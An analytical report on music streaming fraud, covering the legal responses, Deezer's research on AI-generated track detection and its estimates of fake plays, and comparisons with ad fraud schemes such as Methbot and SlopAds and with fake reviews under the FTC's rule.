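Breach of terms is the simplest legal theory and the one streaming services use most. Their contracts ban bots, so they can remove the music and refuse to pay without proving a crime. Houghton writes that for years the industry treated artificial streaming as such a breach, a nuisance for services and distributors to deal with. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a musician whose royalties shrank because of someone else's bots generally has no claim under that person's agreement with Spotify.

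The US rule on mechanical royalties, in part 385 of the federal copyright regulations, excludes manipulated plays from the count, so nobody has to establish who ran the bots or what they intended. The money those plays would have earned goes to other songwriters. In the earlier example, a pool of $9.3 million divided by three billion plays paid 0.31 cents each. If the service found that 300 million of those plays were fake and excluded them, the rate for the rest would rise to 0.34 cents. But the rule carries no penalty and covers only songwriting royalties, which are the smaller share of the money.

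### The Copyright Office asks for evidence

On 7 October 2026, the day after Smith's sentencing, the US Copyright Office published a notice of inquiry, a formal request for information from the public. Houghton calls Smith's case the catalyst. The sentence can't have prompted the inquiry, because the Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* attributes the inquiry to a request from Congress and lists a letter from Representative Fitzgerald dated 21 May, months before the sentencing. Smith's guilty plea in March may have played a part.

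The Office is asking how common streaming fraud is on different services and how it affects the music industry. It also asks what contributes to the fraud, which deterrents work, and whether the solution should be voluntary, regulatory or a new statute. It mentions other kinds of fraud besides bot farms, including click farms, "playlist stuffing" and the hijacking of other people's accounts. According to Houghton, it also asks how fraud relates to AI-generated music, and how to recover stolen royalties and permanently ban offenders. If every distributor had enforced such a ban, Smith could not have moved to a new distributor.

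The first round of comments closed on 23 November, and replies are due by 21 December 2026. The inquiry is meant to inform Congress, so any new offence or duty on streaming services would still need legislation or a separate regulation.

### Is the legal risk too low?

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance was arguing for a tougher sentence when it blamed a "perceived lack of a legal risk", but the record gives its claim some support. If CMU is right that the Danish sentence was the first, nobody anywhere had gone to prison for faking music streams during Smith's first six years, and anyone who thought the legal risk was low in those years was correct.

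The process is also slow. In the Danish case, the Rights Alliance filed its complaint five years after the fraud started, and the verdict came six years after the complaint. Smith ran bots for about seven years before prosecutors charged him.

How well the Danish penalties deter fraud depends heavily on the chance of being caught. Suppose a fraudster makes 3.5 million kroner and would lose all of it and pay a fine of 300,000 if convicted. Confiscation mostly returns him to where he started, so in money alone he still comes out ahead on average unless the chance of conviction is above 92 percent. Three months in prison, legal costs and a possible civil judgment make the fraud less worthwhile.

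When Smith pleaded guilty, he told the judge, "I knew that it was illegal to lie to get money," CMU reports. He carried on anyway, which suggests that the likelihood of punishment mattered more to him than whether the scheme was a crime. In the emails that prosecutors quoted, he worried about services taking down his songs. He may have feared prison as well, but he had good reason to expect a takedown.

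Cooke reports that the music industry welcomed Smith's sentence and wants stronger deterrents. Three prosecutions are too few to judge how much stronger deterrents would achieve, and they leave out anyone who considered the fraud and decided against it. Years of police work may be worthwhile for an $8 million fraud, but they are much harder to justify for a fraudster who makes a few thousand dollars and lives in another country.

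The music industry is also fighting streaming fraud outside the courts. In September 2026 Sony and Universal joined other music companies in forming a group against it, according to Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*. IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, has called on streaming services and distributors to take "decisive action" because they have the data and leverage to prevent fraud. They can also act much sooner than a prosecutor, by refusing to pay royalties on suspicious plays.

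## How much streaming is fake, and how much of that uses AI-generated music?

To withhold royalties from fake plays, a streaming service has to recognise them, which is a separate problem from recognising AI-generated tracks. The Danish executive's bots played recordings with no known AI in them, and some people play AI-generated songs because they like them. Deezer publishes more about both problems than its larger rivals do, and a rough estimate from its figures suggests that AI-generated tracks receive between a tenth and a third of all fake plays.

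### Recognising an AI-generated track

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) cites a survey in which 97 percent of people failed to tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test. Software is much better at telling them apart, because music generators leave traces in the sound that people rarely hear.

Deezer's researchers have published much of the work on these traces. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tried to recognise a generator's decoder, because its musical style is hard to define. One part of a typical generator composes the piece in a compressed form, and the decoder turns the result into a sound wave.

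Researchers compressed 25,000 real tracks and had decoders rebuild each one in nine different ways. The originals and copies contained the same music at the same file quality, so a program couldn't separate them by genre, as it might have if most of the real examples had been classical and most of the AI examples pop. A fairly simple neural network told originals from copies with 99.8 percent accuracy, using snippets of less than a second. It also recognised 99.9 percent of snippets from MusicGen, which composes music from written prompts, as AI-generated.

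In a second paper, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) explained where such traces come from. A decoder has to expand a small set of values into tens of thousands of samples per second. Many decoders do this in steps, each time inserting zeros between the values and then smoothing over the gaps. Inserting zeros copies the signal's spectrum (how much energy it has at each frequency) to higher frequencies at regular intervals. The original spectrum usually has a spike at zero hertz, so the copies add a row of small spikes, and the smoothing is too weak to remove them all.

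If a signal arrives at a rate of *f* values per second and one step multiplies that rate by *k*, spikes can appear at:

**0, f, 2f, 3f, and so on up to kf ÷ 2**

Encodec, an openly available decoder, raises the sample rate in four steps, by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. To produce 48,000 samples per second, it starts from 150 values per second. Spikes can therefore appear in the output's frequency spectrum at every multiple of 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000, for a total of 161 possible spikes.

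The positions of the spikes depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. When the researchers trained one design four times, on three different music collections, the spikes appeared in the same places each time. Their detector averages the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs out the melody, and checks the higher frequencies for spikes. It was trained on tracks from particular versions of Suno and Udio, two popular commercial generators, and recognised every test track from those versions. It recognised only 39.83 percent of tracks from another version of Udio, possibly because Udio had changed the design between versions.

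### What makes the detectors fail

Small changes to the sound can hurt detection even more. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, their first detector's success rate on copies from two of the four decoder types fell from over 99 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Added noise and low-quality compression also hurt its performance badly. The detector still classified nearly all the real music correctly, which suggests that it detects only the traces it was trained on and labels everything else real. If so, music from a new generator or an altered track can pass as human. Further training fixed particular failures, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method".

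Newer work has partly fixed this. Speeding up a track multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so on a logarithmic scale the whole row of spikes moves sideways but keeps its shape. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), including two Deezer researchers, present a detector that finds this shape wherever it moves. Their score combines how many AI tracks a detector catches with how often its flags are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On speed-altered tracks from a recent version of Suno, the new detector scored 0.986 and the older method 0.675, although both had trained on altered tracks. On pitch-shifted tracks from the same generator, the new detector scored only 0.279. It also needs retraining for each new generator.

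*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026), an outside test, compared 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks. Deezer's published method was 97.6 percent accurate on unaltered music but missed 93.6 percent of AI tracks with a changed pitch or tempo. Two commercial detectors did worse on unaltered music. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9 percent of the AI tracks, and Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8 percent of the human ones.

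The researchers also tested the detectors on human-made music from an unfamiliar collection, all uploaded before 2010. Deezer's method correctly passed 94.4 percent of these tracks, and only two other detectors passed more than 60 percent. Even Deezer's method wrongly flagged about one human track in 18.

Deezer reports far fewer mistakes for the detector it uses, with about 2 misses per 1,000 AI tracks and fewer than 1 false alarm per 10,000 human tracks. If people upload 90,000 tracks a day, that rate would produce at most nine false alarms, compared with about 5,000 at the rate in the outside test. Liu and colleagues tested a different detector from the one Deezer uses. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues explain in *AI-Music Detection*, the page that accompanies their code, that the working version has several unpublished layers. Deezer can measure its error rate only on tracks whose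 origin it knows, and those may not include tracks that a fraudster has altered to evade detection.

Dugelay and colleagues warn that false alarms could cause real musicians "irreparable financial and reputational harm", and want a person involved before a service penalises anyone. They also worry about musicians who use AI for part of a song. Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, which aren't always easy to distinguish from partly AI-generated ones.

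### Recognising a fake play

Anyone with the audio file can test whether a track is AI-generated, but most of the evidence about whether a play is fake is in the service's private records. Services describe their detection methods only in general terms. According to *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025), services such as Spotify use data including the location of the internet connection and the account's listening pattern. Researchers have also tried anomaly detection, which picks out unusual behaviour, and graph methods, which treat the data as a network and can reveal groups of accounts that behave alike.

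Many of these signals can have an innocent explanation. An account that plays music day and night, as Smith's did, might belong to a café, and a thousand accounts that play the same obscure band might belong to its fans, as happened when Vulfpeck asked people to stream silence. It is much harder to explain a thousand accounts that play day and night and all favour the same several hundred unknown artists. Spreading plays over many tracks therefore does little to make the accounts look ordinary.

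Some of the research is quite old. *FLOCK* (Shah, 2016) looked for bot audiences on live video, using data on 16 million views of 92,000 broadcasts. When its system flagged a whole broadcast, it was right more than 98 percent of the time. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020), a survey of research on bought popularity, mentions a method for telling bots from people on SoundCloud, a music-sharing site.

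Shah tested how well his system caught large attacks by adding simulated ones to the real data, and it found over 90 percent of those fake views. Researchers need tests like this because they rarely know which real views were fake, whereas with AI music they can generate a track themselves and be certain of its origin. Streaming services can measure how often they catch the fake plays they already know about, but not how many others they miss. Deezer's July statement gives error rates for its AI-track detector but none for its fake-play detector. A Journal of Musical Things quotes Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, as saying "we check and validate every single play", but a fake play can pass a check.

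### Deezer's figures since January 2025

Fully AI-generated tracks rose from about a tenth of Deezer's daily uploads to around half in a year and a half. Deezer has announced new figures every few months. *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* (Music Business Worldwide), *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (Music In Africa, 2025) and *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (ChannelNews) report the 2025 figures. *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (Music In Africa) covers January 2026, and the ChannelNews article also covers April 2026.

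| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays | Fraudulent share of those plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | – | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% |

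(The 85 percent refers to plays in 2025, even in the later announcements.)

The headline of Deezer's July statement omits the words "on peak days", so the average AI share of uploads in June may have been slightly below half. The table also implies that Deezer received about 100,000 tracks a day at the start of 2025 and roughly 180,000 in June 2026. About 90,000 a day were not AI-generated in both periods. People seem to be uploading about as much human-made music as before, and AI tracks account for nearly all the growth.

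Deezer's running totals don't match its daily figures. It counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and, according to Wendel, more than 42 million by the end of August 2026. That increase averages about 118,000 tracks a day over the first eight months of 2026, well above the 90,000 a day it reported in June. The later total may also include older AI tracks that Deezer found in its catalogue.

Upload counts are a poor measure of listening because a generated track costs almost nothing to make and upload. Deezer attributes AI tracks' low share of plays to its decision to keep them out of recommendations. That may be part of the reason, but Apple Music reports an even lower share. Schusser said in an April 2026 interview, according to AppleInsider, that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of deliveries and less than 0.5 percent of listening. Weak demand may also explain the low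 share. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate in which listeners' interest in AI music declined.

Many people have some AI music, often without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The 57 percent figure includes people with only one such track, so it is consistent with AI music making up a small share of plays.

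Deezer says it is "evident" that people upload AI-generated tracks mainly for fraud. Its figures don't establish this, because they count plays, not uploaders. A few fraudsters using bots could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anybody hears. Deezer plans to remove AI tracks that have had no plays for six months, which suggests that it has many of them.

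### How many fake plays go to AI tracks?

Deezer judged 8 percent of all plays in its catalogue fraudulent in 2025. Together with the figures in the table, this gives a rough answer:

**AI tracks' share of fake plays = AI tracks' share of all plays × fraudulent fraction of those plays ÷ 8%**

| Out of 1,000 plays on Deezer | If AI tracks get 1% of plays | If AI tracks get 3% of plays |
|---|---|---|
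| Plays of AI tracks | 10 | 30 |
| Fake plays of AI tracks | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| Fake plays of other music | 71.5 | 54.5 |
| **AI tracks' share of fake plays** | **11%** | **32%** |
| Fake share of other music's plays | 7.2% | 5.6% |

A play of an AI track is therefore 12 to 15 times as likely to be fake as a play of any other track. But other music gets so many more plays that it still accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the fake ones. Even if every play of an AI track were fake, AI tracks would account for at most 30 of the 80 fake plays.

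This is less surprising given that people want fake plays for different reasons. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* notes that some people manipulate streams to influence the charts. A singer who wants to look popular needs plays of her own songs, so a catalogue of generated tracks is no use to her. Generated tracks suit someone who wants only royalties and doesn't care whose name is on them.

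The estimate combines figures from different dates. The 8 percent and 85 percent describe 2025, while the range of 1 to 3 percent first appears in January 2026. With the September 2025 figures of 0.5 percent and 70 percent, AI tracks would account for only about 4 percent of fake plays. The true share for 2025 may therefore be near or below the bottom of the estimated range, and it may have risen since. Deezer also doesn't explain whether "up to 85 percent" describes the whole year or the worst part of it. A lower average would reduce the AI share further.

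Deezer may also be more likely to flag a play as fraudulent if the track is AI-generated, though it has not said whether it does this. If it does, some of the gap between 85 percent and 8 percent would reflect Deezer's rules rather than fraudsters' behaviour.

These figures come from Deezer's own detectors, and Deezer has a commercial interest in them. It has licensed its AI-track detector to other businesses since January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* reports that Deezer's free playlist scanner appears beside an invitation to move one's music library to Deezer. Alarming numbers about AI music help promote both its detector and its streaming service. That isn't a reason to think Deezer invented the numbers, and it also publishes the 8 percent figure needed to work out that most fake plays go to other music.

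### Estimates from elsewhere

Apple Music reports far less fraud. It found up to 2 billion fake plays in 2025, less than 0.5 percent of all listening, according to RouteNote, a distributor. Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, puts the royalties for those plays at about $17 million, or 0.85 cents a play.

Deezer's 8 percent is at least 16 times Apple's rate. Bots may actually be rarer on Apple Music, which has no free tier, so every account costs money once any trial ends. Apple may also define fraud more narrowly, or miss more of it. Its figures imply more than 400 billion plays in 2025. If 8 percent of those had been fake, over $270 million in royalties would have been at stake, at 0.85 cents per play.

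The Deezer calculation can't be repeated for Apple Music because the share of AI plays that were fake is unknown. Apple puts both fake plays and plays of AI tracks below 0.5 percent, and a letter it published in May 2026 describes AI music as "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. The two groups could overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

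Spotify's best-known figure is the number of "spammy" tracks it removed in a year, which was more than 75 million according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* (September 2025). That is about 205,000 tracks a day, roughly twice as many as Deezer was receiving in total at the time, so Spotify was probably removing older material as well. The figure doesn't show what share of Spotify's plays are fake, because a spam track may never have had a fake play and bots can also play legitimate songs.

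In 2023 the Centre national de la musique, a French public body, estimated that 1 to 3 percent of music streams in France in 2021 were fake, based on several services. Deezer's figure of 8 percent for 2025 is much higher, but the increase could reflect more fraud, better detection or both. For the US, an up-to-date estimate from The MLC would be useful because it receives play counts from many services.

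Companies that sell fraud detection tend to give higher numbers. One of them, Beatdapp, has estimated that about a tenth of all streams are fake. Its business depends on music companies believing they have a serious problem, so its estimate needs independent support. Streaming services have the opposite interest, since a low figure reassures artists and advertisers. Yet Deezer's 8 percent is closer to Beatdapp's estimate than to Apple's, which makes Beatdapp's harder to dismiss.

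### What undetected fraud would change

The true share of fake plays is probably higher than each service reports, because some go undetected. Smith's bots, for example, were still playing his songs on several services years after the first warnings. Nobody can say how much higher the true share is, and a service could even report too high a share if it wrongly flagged more real plays than the number of fake ones it missed.

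If Deezer misses many fake plays, almost all of them are probably plays of tracks it believes people made, even though a large catalogue of AI tracks is good for hiding fakes. Deezer already judges up to 85 percent of the plays of known AI tracks fake. At that rate, only 1.5 to 4.5 of every 1,000 plays on the service are plays of known AI tracks that Deezer counts as genuine, so few additional fakes could be among them. If Deezer misses as many fake plays as it catches, the true number is 160 per 1,000 instead of 80, and known AI tracks could account for at most 30 of the 160, or 19 percent.

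Some of those tracks may be AI-generated too. If a fraudster alters his tracks so that the AI detector misses them, Deezer counts their fake plays as fraud on human music. AI tracks would receive half of the 80 fake plays that Deezer catches only if between 27 and 44 percent of the fake plays it now attributes to other music went to AI tracks it failed to recognise. That share is far higher than Deezer's reported error rate suggests, but it isn't impossible if fraudsters routinely change the pitch of their tracks.

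Fraudsters may not have had much reason to avoid Deezer's AI label in 2025. Deezer kept labelled tracks out of its recommendations, which would hurt a musician who wanted listeners, but a fraudster's bots play whatever he tells them to, recommended or not. The label did him very little harm unless it also led Deezer to examine the plays more closely.

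## How do fake audiences and generated content earn money in advertising and reviews?

Advertisers were paying for fake audiences before Smith started using bots. Websites and apps earn money when visitors see or click on ads, so anyone who can make software pass for a visitor can collect that money. Fake reviews earn money less directly, by raising a seller's average rating, which brings in more customers. Both businesses have dealt with fakes for years, and advertisers have changed how they pay because of them.

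### How an ad view turns into money

When someone opens a web page, the site usually sells its ad space in an automatic auction while the page loads. The site sends out a bid request describing the page and the visitor (for example, a newspaper's home page and somebody in Ohio using Chrome on a laptop). Software acting for advertisers places bids, the winner's ad appears, and a measurement company counts the view. Advertisers typically pay per thousand views, though some pay per click. Several companies each take a share of the money before it reaches the site.

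Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per thousand views and 60 percent of that reaches the site. A million views earn the site $6,000. The advertiser doesn't see the page or the visitor and relies on the descriptions of them in the bid request, so a fake page with fake visitors earns the same amount if nobody notices.

A fake play costs every musician on the streaming service a tiny amount, while a fake ad view adds a charge to one advertiser's bill, which gives that advertiser a reason to check for fraud. But the companies between the advertiser and the publisher earn fees on fake views too, just as streaming services earn money from bot accounts.

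The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that don't come from genuine interest. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for counting audiences, avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent, which a measurement company can't always establish. Visits from a program that loads pages to classify their content aren't fraudulent, but advertisers still shouldn't pay for them. The US rule on mechanical royalties treats manipulated plays similarly.

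### Methbot

Between September 2014 and December 2016, a Russian named Aleksandr Zhukov faked both the web pages that carried ads and the visitors who viewed them. According to the Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, his company, Media Methane, presented itself as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place ads on websites. Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in Dallas and Amsterdam and had them load the ads on blank pages. He told the other networks that these pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times and the Staten Island Advance. He mostly targeted video ads, which paid better, according to The Record.

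Zhukov also had to make his servers look like human users. His programs, which were more sophisticated than Smith's macros, imitated ordinary browsers, simulated mouse movements and sometimes stopped a video halfway. He leased more than 765,000 internet addresses, about 380 for each server, and registered them falsely so that they seemed to belong to American homes and businesses.

Zhukov needed no content because he used the publishers' names. Smith couldn't use famous songs in the same way, because their owners would have received the royalties.

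Advertisers and other companies paid more than $7 million for the fake views. That is about $260,000 a month, over twice what Smith reported earning in June 2019. Zhukov kept 75 percent of the proceeds, and the Justice Department puts his share at more than $4.8 million. That implies total proceeds of about $6.4 million, so the other networks may have kept the rest of the $7 million as fees.

Zhukov called himself the "king of fraud", but he maintained his innocence and said he had developed AI tools for an "absolutely legal" advertising business. After a three-week trial in 2021, a jury convicted him of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiring to commit both. That November, Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

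Smith took a similar amount and got 18 months. His sentence was shorter partly because he pleaded guilty to one count with a maximum of five years, while Zhukov fought four counts and lost. Zhukov's case also complicates the argument that longer sentences would deter streaming fraud. Smith kept running bots through Zhukov's arrest in 2018 and sentencing in 2021. He may never have heard of Methbot, or may have thought an advertising case had little to do with music.

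### SlopAds

A more recent fraud used other people's phones. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), who work for HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, described it in September 2025 in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*. They named it SlopAds and linked it to 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads. According to HUMAN Security (2025), the apps opened browser windows hidden from the phone's owner, visited "cashout" sites that the fraudsters controlled, and clicked on the ads there.

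Real phones solved a problem that had cost Zhukov a good deal of work. A hijacked phone already has a real screen, a real browser and a home internet connection, so the fraudster has less to imitate. (Hijacked streaming accounts offer a similar advantage.)

At its peak, SlopAds sent out 2.3 billion bid requests a day, or about 60 for each download, which wouldn't look extraordinary on a phone whose owner browses a lot. Smith's songs followed the same pattern, with fairly ordinary activity on each one adding up to an enormous total. But a bid request only offers an ad space for sale, so to estimate income from the 2.3 billion, we would need to know how many spaces advertisers bought and at what price.

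Despite its name, SlopAds is better evidence of automated audiences than of generated content. TechRadar's *A huge Android ad fraud network was distributing malware through 224 apps* describes the apps as AI-themed, but that doesn't mean AI made them or the cashout sites. Generated content would suit this kind of fraud, because a site the fraudster owns needs something on its pages and can't rely on a newspaper's name as Methbot did.

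The SlopAds figures come from HUMAN, a company with a product to sell. HUMAN also investigated Methbot, when it was called White Ops, and a jury later convicted the man responsible. The SlopAds findings have not been tested in court. Their main outside support is that Google removed the apps from its store and alerted users, according to TechRadar. This makes it likely that the apps broke Google's rules, but it doesn't confirm HUMAN's estimate of the traffic.

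### What advertisers changed about payment

Methbot depended on buyers believing that an unknown company could sell ad space on The New York Times. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which each site names the companies that may sell its ad space. Buyers can then reject offers from anyone else. Media Methane would have needed a place on the newspaper's list, or a listed network willing to pass its offers along.

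The list identifies the seller, not the visitor. It would have done little to stop SlopAds, whose operators controlled the cashout sites and could have authorised any seller they liked. Fraudsters have also kept finding ways to misstate where an ad appears. MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting* reports that the Media Rating Council had to extend its guidance to new variants of domain spoofing (passing off one site as another) and to "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to carry ads. So the lists blocked an easy method of spoofing but didn't end it. The money they saved is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much spoofing there would have been without them.

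A second change was to refund advertisers for invalid traffic. Google follows industry guidelines for counting clicks and for detecting and handling invalid ones, and an accounting firm audits its compliance. Refunds protect advertisers only from the invalid traffic that someone detects. They hurt the fraudster only if the company that pays the refund can recover the money from him. Otherwise that company bears the loss, which at least gives it a reason to look harder for fraud.

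Ads can reach even bots that identify themselves as bots, which are the easiest kind to recognise. Adalytics, a company that analyses online advertising, found that video ads for Lego, Visa, The Wall Street Journal and others were shown to such bots, including some running in Google Cloud data centres. The advertisers were not necessarily charged for these views, because a measurement company can still remove a bot's view before the bill goes out.

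Delaying payment gives the company time to find fakes before paying for them, so it helps more when detection is fast. Methbot ran for about 27 months, so a two-month delay would have cost Zhukov only his last two months of income, roughly $520,000, or 7 percent of the total. If someone had caught him after three months, the same delay would have cost him two thirds of what he had earned by then. Smith could also have tolerated a short delay, because the warnings he received took months or years to affect his income.

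Paying per sale makes fake visitors almost worthless. If a shop pays a 5 percent commission on a $100 purchase, a bot would have to spend $100 to earn $5. Fraudsters responded by claiming credit for real purchases. In a practice called cookie stuffing, a website secretly marks its visitors' browsers as if it had referred them to the shop, then collects a commission if they happen to buy something there. Two of eBay's largest marketing partners pleaded guilty to wire fraud for collecting commissions this way on real purchases they had not referred.

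Payment per sale also doesn't suit every advertiser. A car maker may show someone an ad in March and sell her a car in October, and no commission system can reliably connect the two. Such advertisers keep paying for views, which bots can still produce.

### When the visitor is an AI agent

Measurement companies have so far held that advertisers shouldn't pay for automated visits. AI agents that browse for a customer make this less clear. If someone asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon, the agent might open twenty pages and load all their ads. No person sees the ads, but a real customer may book a room within the hour.

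The Media Rating Council has not settled how to count such visits. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agents among its grey areas, under the heading of "agentic validity". The council expects to finish new standards in phases by early 2027. For other automated visitors it describes three developments:

- More AI crawlers declare themselves openly. These belong to "general" invalid traffic, the kind that routine checks can filter out.
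- More crawlers hide or falsify their identity.
- More bots imitate human behaviour well enough that only closer analysis can catch them.

The guidance also mentions "publisher collateral damage". If AI companies crawl a newspaper's site for training data, the site's share of invalid traffic goes up, and advertisers may become wary of the publisher even though it did nothing wrong.

Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify, which sells advertising measurement, argues in AdExchanger that filtering out everything non-human is "too blunt" and that the industry should distinguish fraudulent bots from agents acting for real people. His company would presumably sell the service that tells them apart, but the distinction is reasonable. Publishers also have to decide which agents to let in. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* reports on draft advice to help them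 decide. The draft was open for comment until June 2026.

If advertisers began paying for visits by software agents acting for real customers, fraudsters could disguise their bots as those agents. At present a bot has to pass for a person, because a visit from a declared bot should earn nothing. Passing for an agent would be easier, since an agent is also software. A measurement company would need evidence that a customer exists, such as a login or a later purchase. Payment per sale avoids much of this problem because an advertiser such as a hotel pays only when somebody books.

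### How a fake review pays

A star rating is a proxy for quality, and products with better ratings tend to rank higher in search results and sell more. In research published in 2022, the economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found that Amazon sellers exploited this by recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price, sometimes adding a small commission.

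The researchers identified about 1,500 such products by hand and tracked their ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales ranks. Ratings and review counts rose while the sellers were buying reviews, but the increase didn't last. The researchers used a short period when Amazon changed how it policed reviews to test whether the reviews themselves increased sales, and concluded that manipulation had a large effect.

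The study found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. Real customers had evidently been disappointed, which suggests that sellers bought reviews mostly for poor products. This is evidence against the idea that bought reviews could be defended as advertising that helps good new products get noticed.

It also shows the limits of verified-purchase rules, which give a review a badge or extra weight if the reviewer bought the product through the site, as these recruits did. The rule still makes fake reviews more expensive. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $5 to make and ship, and carries $6 in Amazon fees. The seller refunds the reviewer $20 and spends $5 on the product but receives only $14 from Amazon, so each fake review costs him $11 before any commission. He makes $9 on a genuine sale, so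 the review pays for itself if it brings in two more customers, and a good review may keep attracting customers for months.

AI can write such a review but can't buy the product, so the rule protects a shop better against large numbers of generated reviews than against a seller who is willing to pay for each one. It doesn't help on sites where people review plumbers or dentists, because those sites usually have no record of who paid for the work.

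The best-known estimate of AI-written reviews covers those same trades. The Associated Press reported in December 2024 that the Transparency Company, which makes software for detecting fake reviews, had analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14 percent of them likely fake and 2.3 million, about 3 percent, partly or entirely AI-generated. Even if every AI-written review was fake, AI would account for only about 23 percent of the fakes. That is within the 11 to 32 percent range estimated for AI tracks and fake plays on Deezer, though the similarity may be a coincidence. Like other companies that sell detection tools, the Transparency Company has a commercial interest in high numbers. Some of the 2.3 million reviews are probably honest, since a satisfied patient may ask a chatbot to tidy up her writing.

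### Drowning out bad reviews

A current US case concerns ratings that can be faked without a purchase. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, and its owner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that referred the case, says the company invented thousands of local repair firms, gave them online profiles and posted five-star reviews from customers who didn't exist. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme* reports more than 15,000 profiles. People who called a supposedly local number reached representatives elsewhere, some of them in the Philippines, and often no technician came.

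Those customers left one-star reviews, and the company allegedly posted fake five-star ones to dilute them. If a profile has *n* real one-star reviews and *f* fake five-star reviews, its average is:

**average = (n + 5f) ÷ (n + f)**

| Average the company wants | Fake five-star reviews needed per real one-star review |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 7 |
| 4.8 | 19 |

Seven invented reviews for each angry customer's review can thus produce a 4.5-star average. The fake reviews dilute the real ones, much as fake plays dilute real plays in a pro-rata royalty pool. Using thousands of names would have helped too, because a customer unhappy with one firm could call another without knowing that the same company ran both. These remain allegations, and Premium Home Service has not been found liable.

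### The FTC's rule and its first cases

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. Dudukovich (2026), in *Seeing Stars*, divides what it bans into six practices:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews;
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative;
- reviews by a company's own managers and employees that don't disclose the connection;
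- review sites that look independent but belong to a company they review;
- suppressing bad reviews by intimidation, or hiding them while claiming to show them all;
- buying or selling fake signs of influence on social media, such as followers, likes and views.

The FTC's rule covers AI-generated reviews because it bans reviews by people who don't exist, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”*. A star rating with no text also counts as a review, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation from companies that knowingly break the rule. If a court counted each review as a violation, a thousand fake reviews could in theory bring a penalty of about $53 million.

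The ban on fake signs of influence comes closest to addressing artificial streaming. It fits sites that sell plays to musicians who want to look popular, but it probably would have been little use against Smith, who wanted only the royalties.

Enforcement started slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. Inside Privacy called these the first public enforcement under the rule, but DLA Piper (2025) identifies one earlier case, against Growth Cave. The company allegedly used testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it.

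The case closest to Smith's pairing of generated content and bots came in April 2026, when the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. The FTC also alleged that the company used bots to run fake social media profiles and post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages, so that both the commenters and the comments were artificial, like Smith's listeners and most of his songs. TruHeight agreed to a $4 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the company and its founders couldn't pay it all. The FTC has since made the order final.

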